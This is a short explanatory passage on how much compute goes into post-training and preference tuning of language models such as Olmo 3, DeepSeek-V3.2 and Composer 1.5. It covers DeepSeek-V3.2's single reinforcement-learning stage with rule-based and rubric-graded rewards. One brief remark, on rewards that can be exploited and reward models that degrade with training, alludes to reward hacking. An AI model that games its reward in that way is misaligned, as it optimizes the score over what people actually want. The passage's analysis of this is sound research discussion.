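Preference tuning alone still takes a small fraction of the compute in Olmo 3, the recent model family with the clearest compute records. Post-training as a whole has grown well beyond that. In 2022, OpenAI put everything after GPT-3's pretraining at less than 2% of pretraining compute. The figure is above 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Olmo 3.1 Think, and above 100% for Composer 1.5. The growth came mostly from training on tasks with checkable results, so the newer percentages don't measure the compute needed to make a model helpful or polite.

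The compute used for preference tuning is also becoming harder to measure. DeepSeek-V3.2 learned reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning, so it had no separate preference-tuning run. Rules supplied the reward for reasoning and agent tasks, while a reward model graded answers to general requests against criteria written for each prompt. If such criteria prove harder to exploit than a single learned score, developers will have a reason to spend more compute on preferences too. Preference tuning has used little compute so far partly because reward models soon become unreliable as training continues, and a model that has reached that point may still fall short of what people want.
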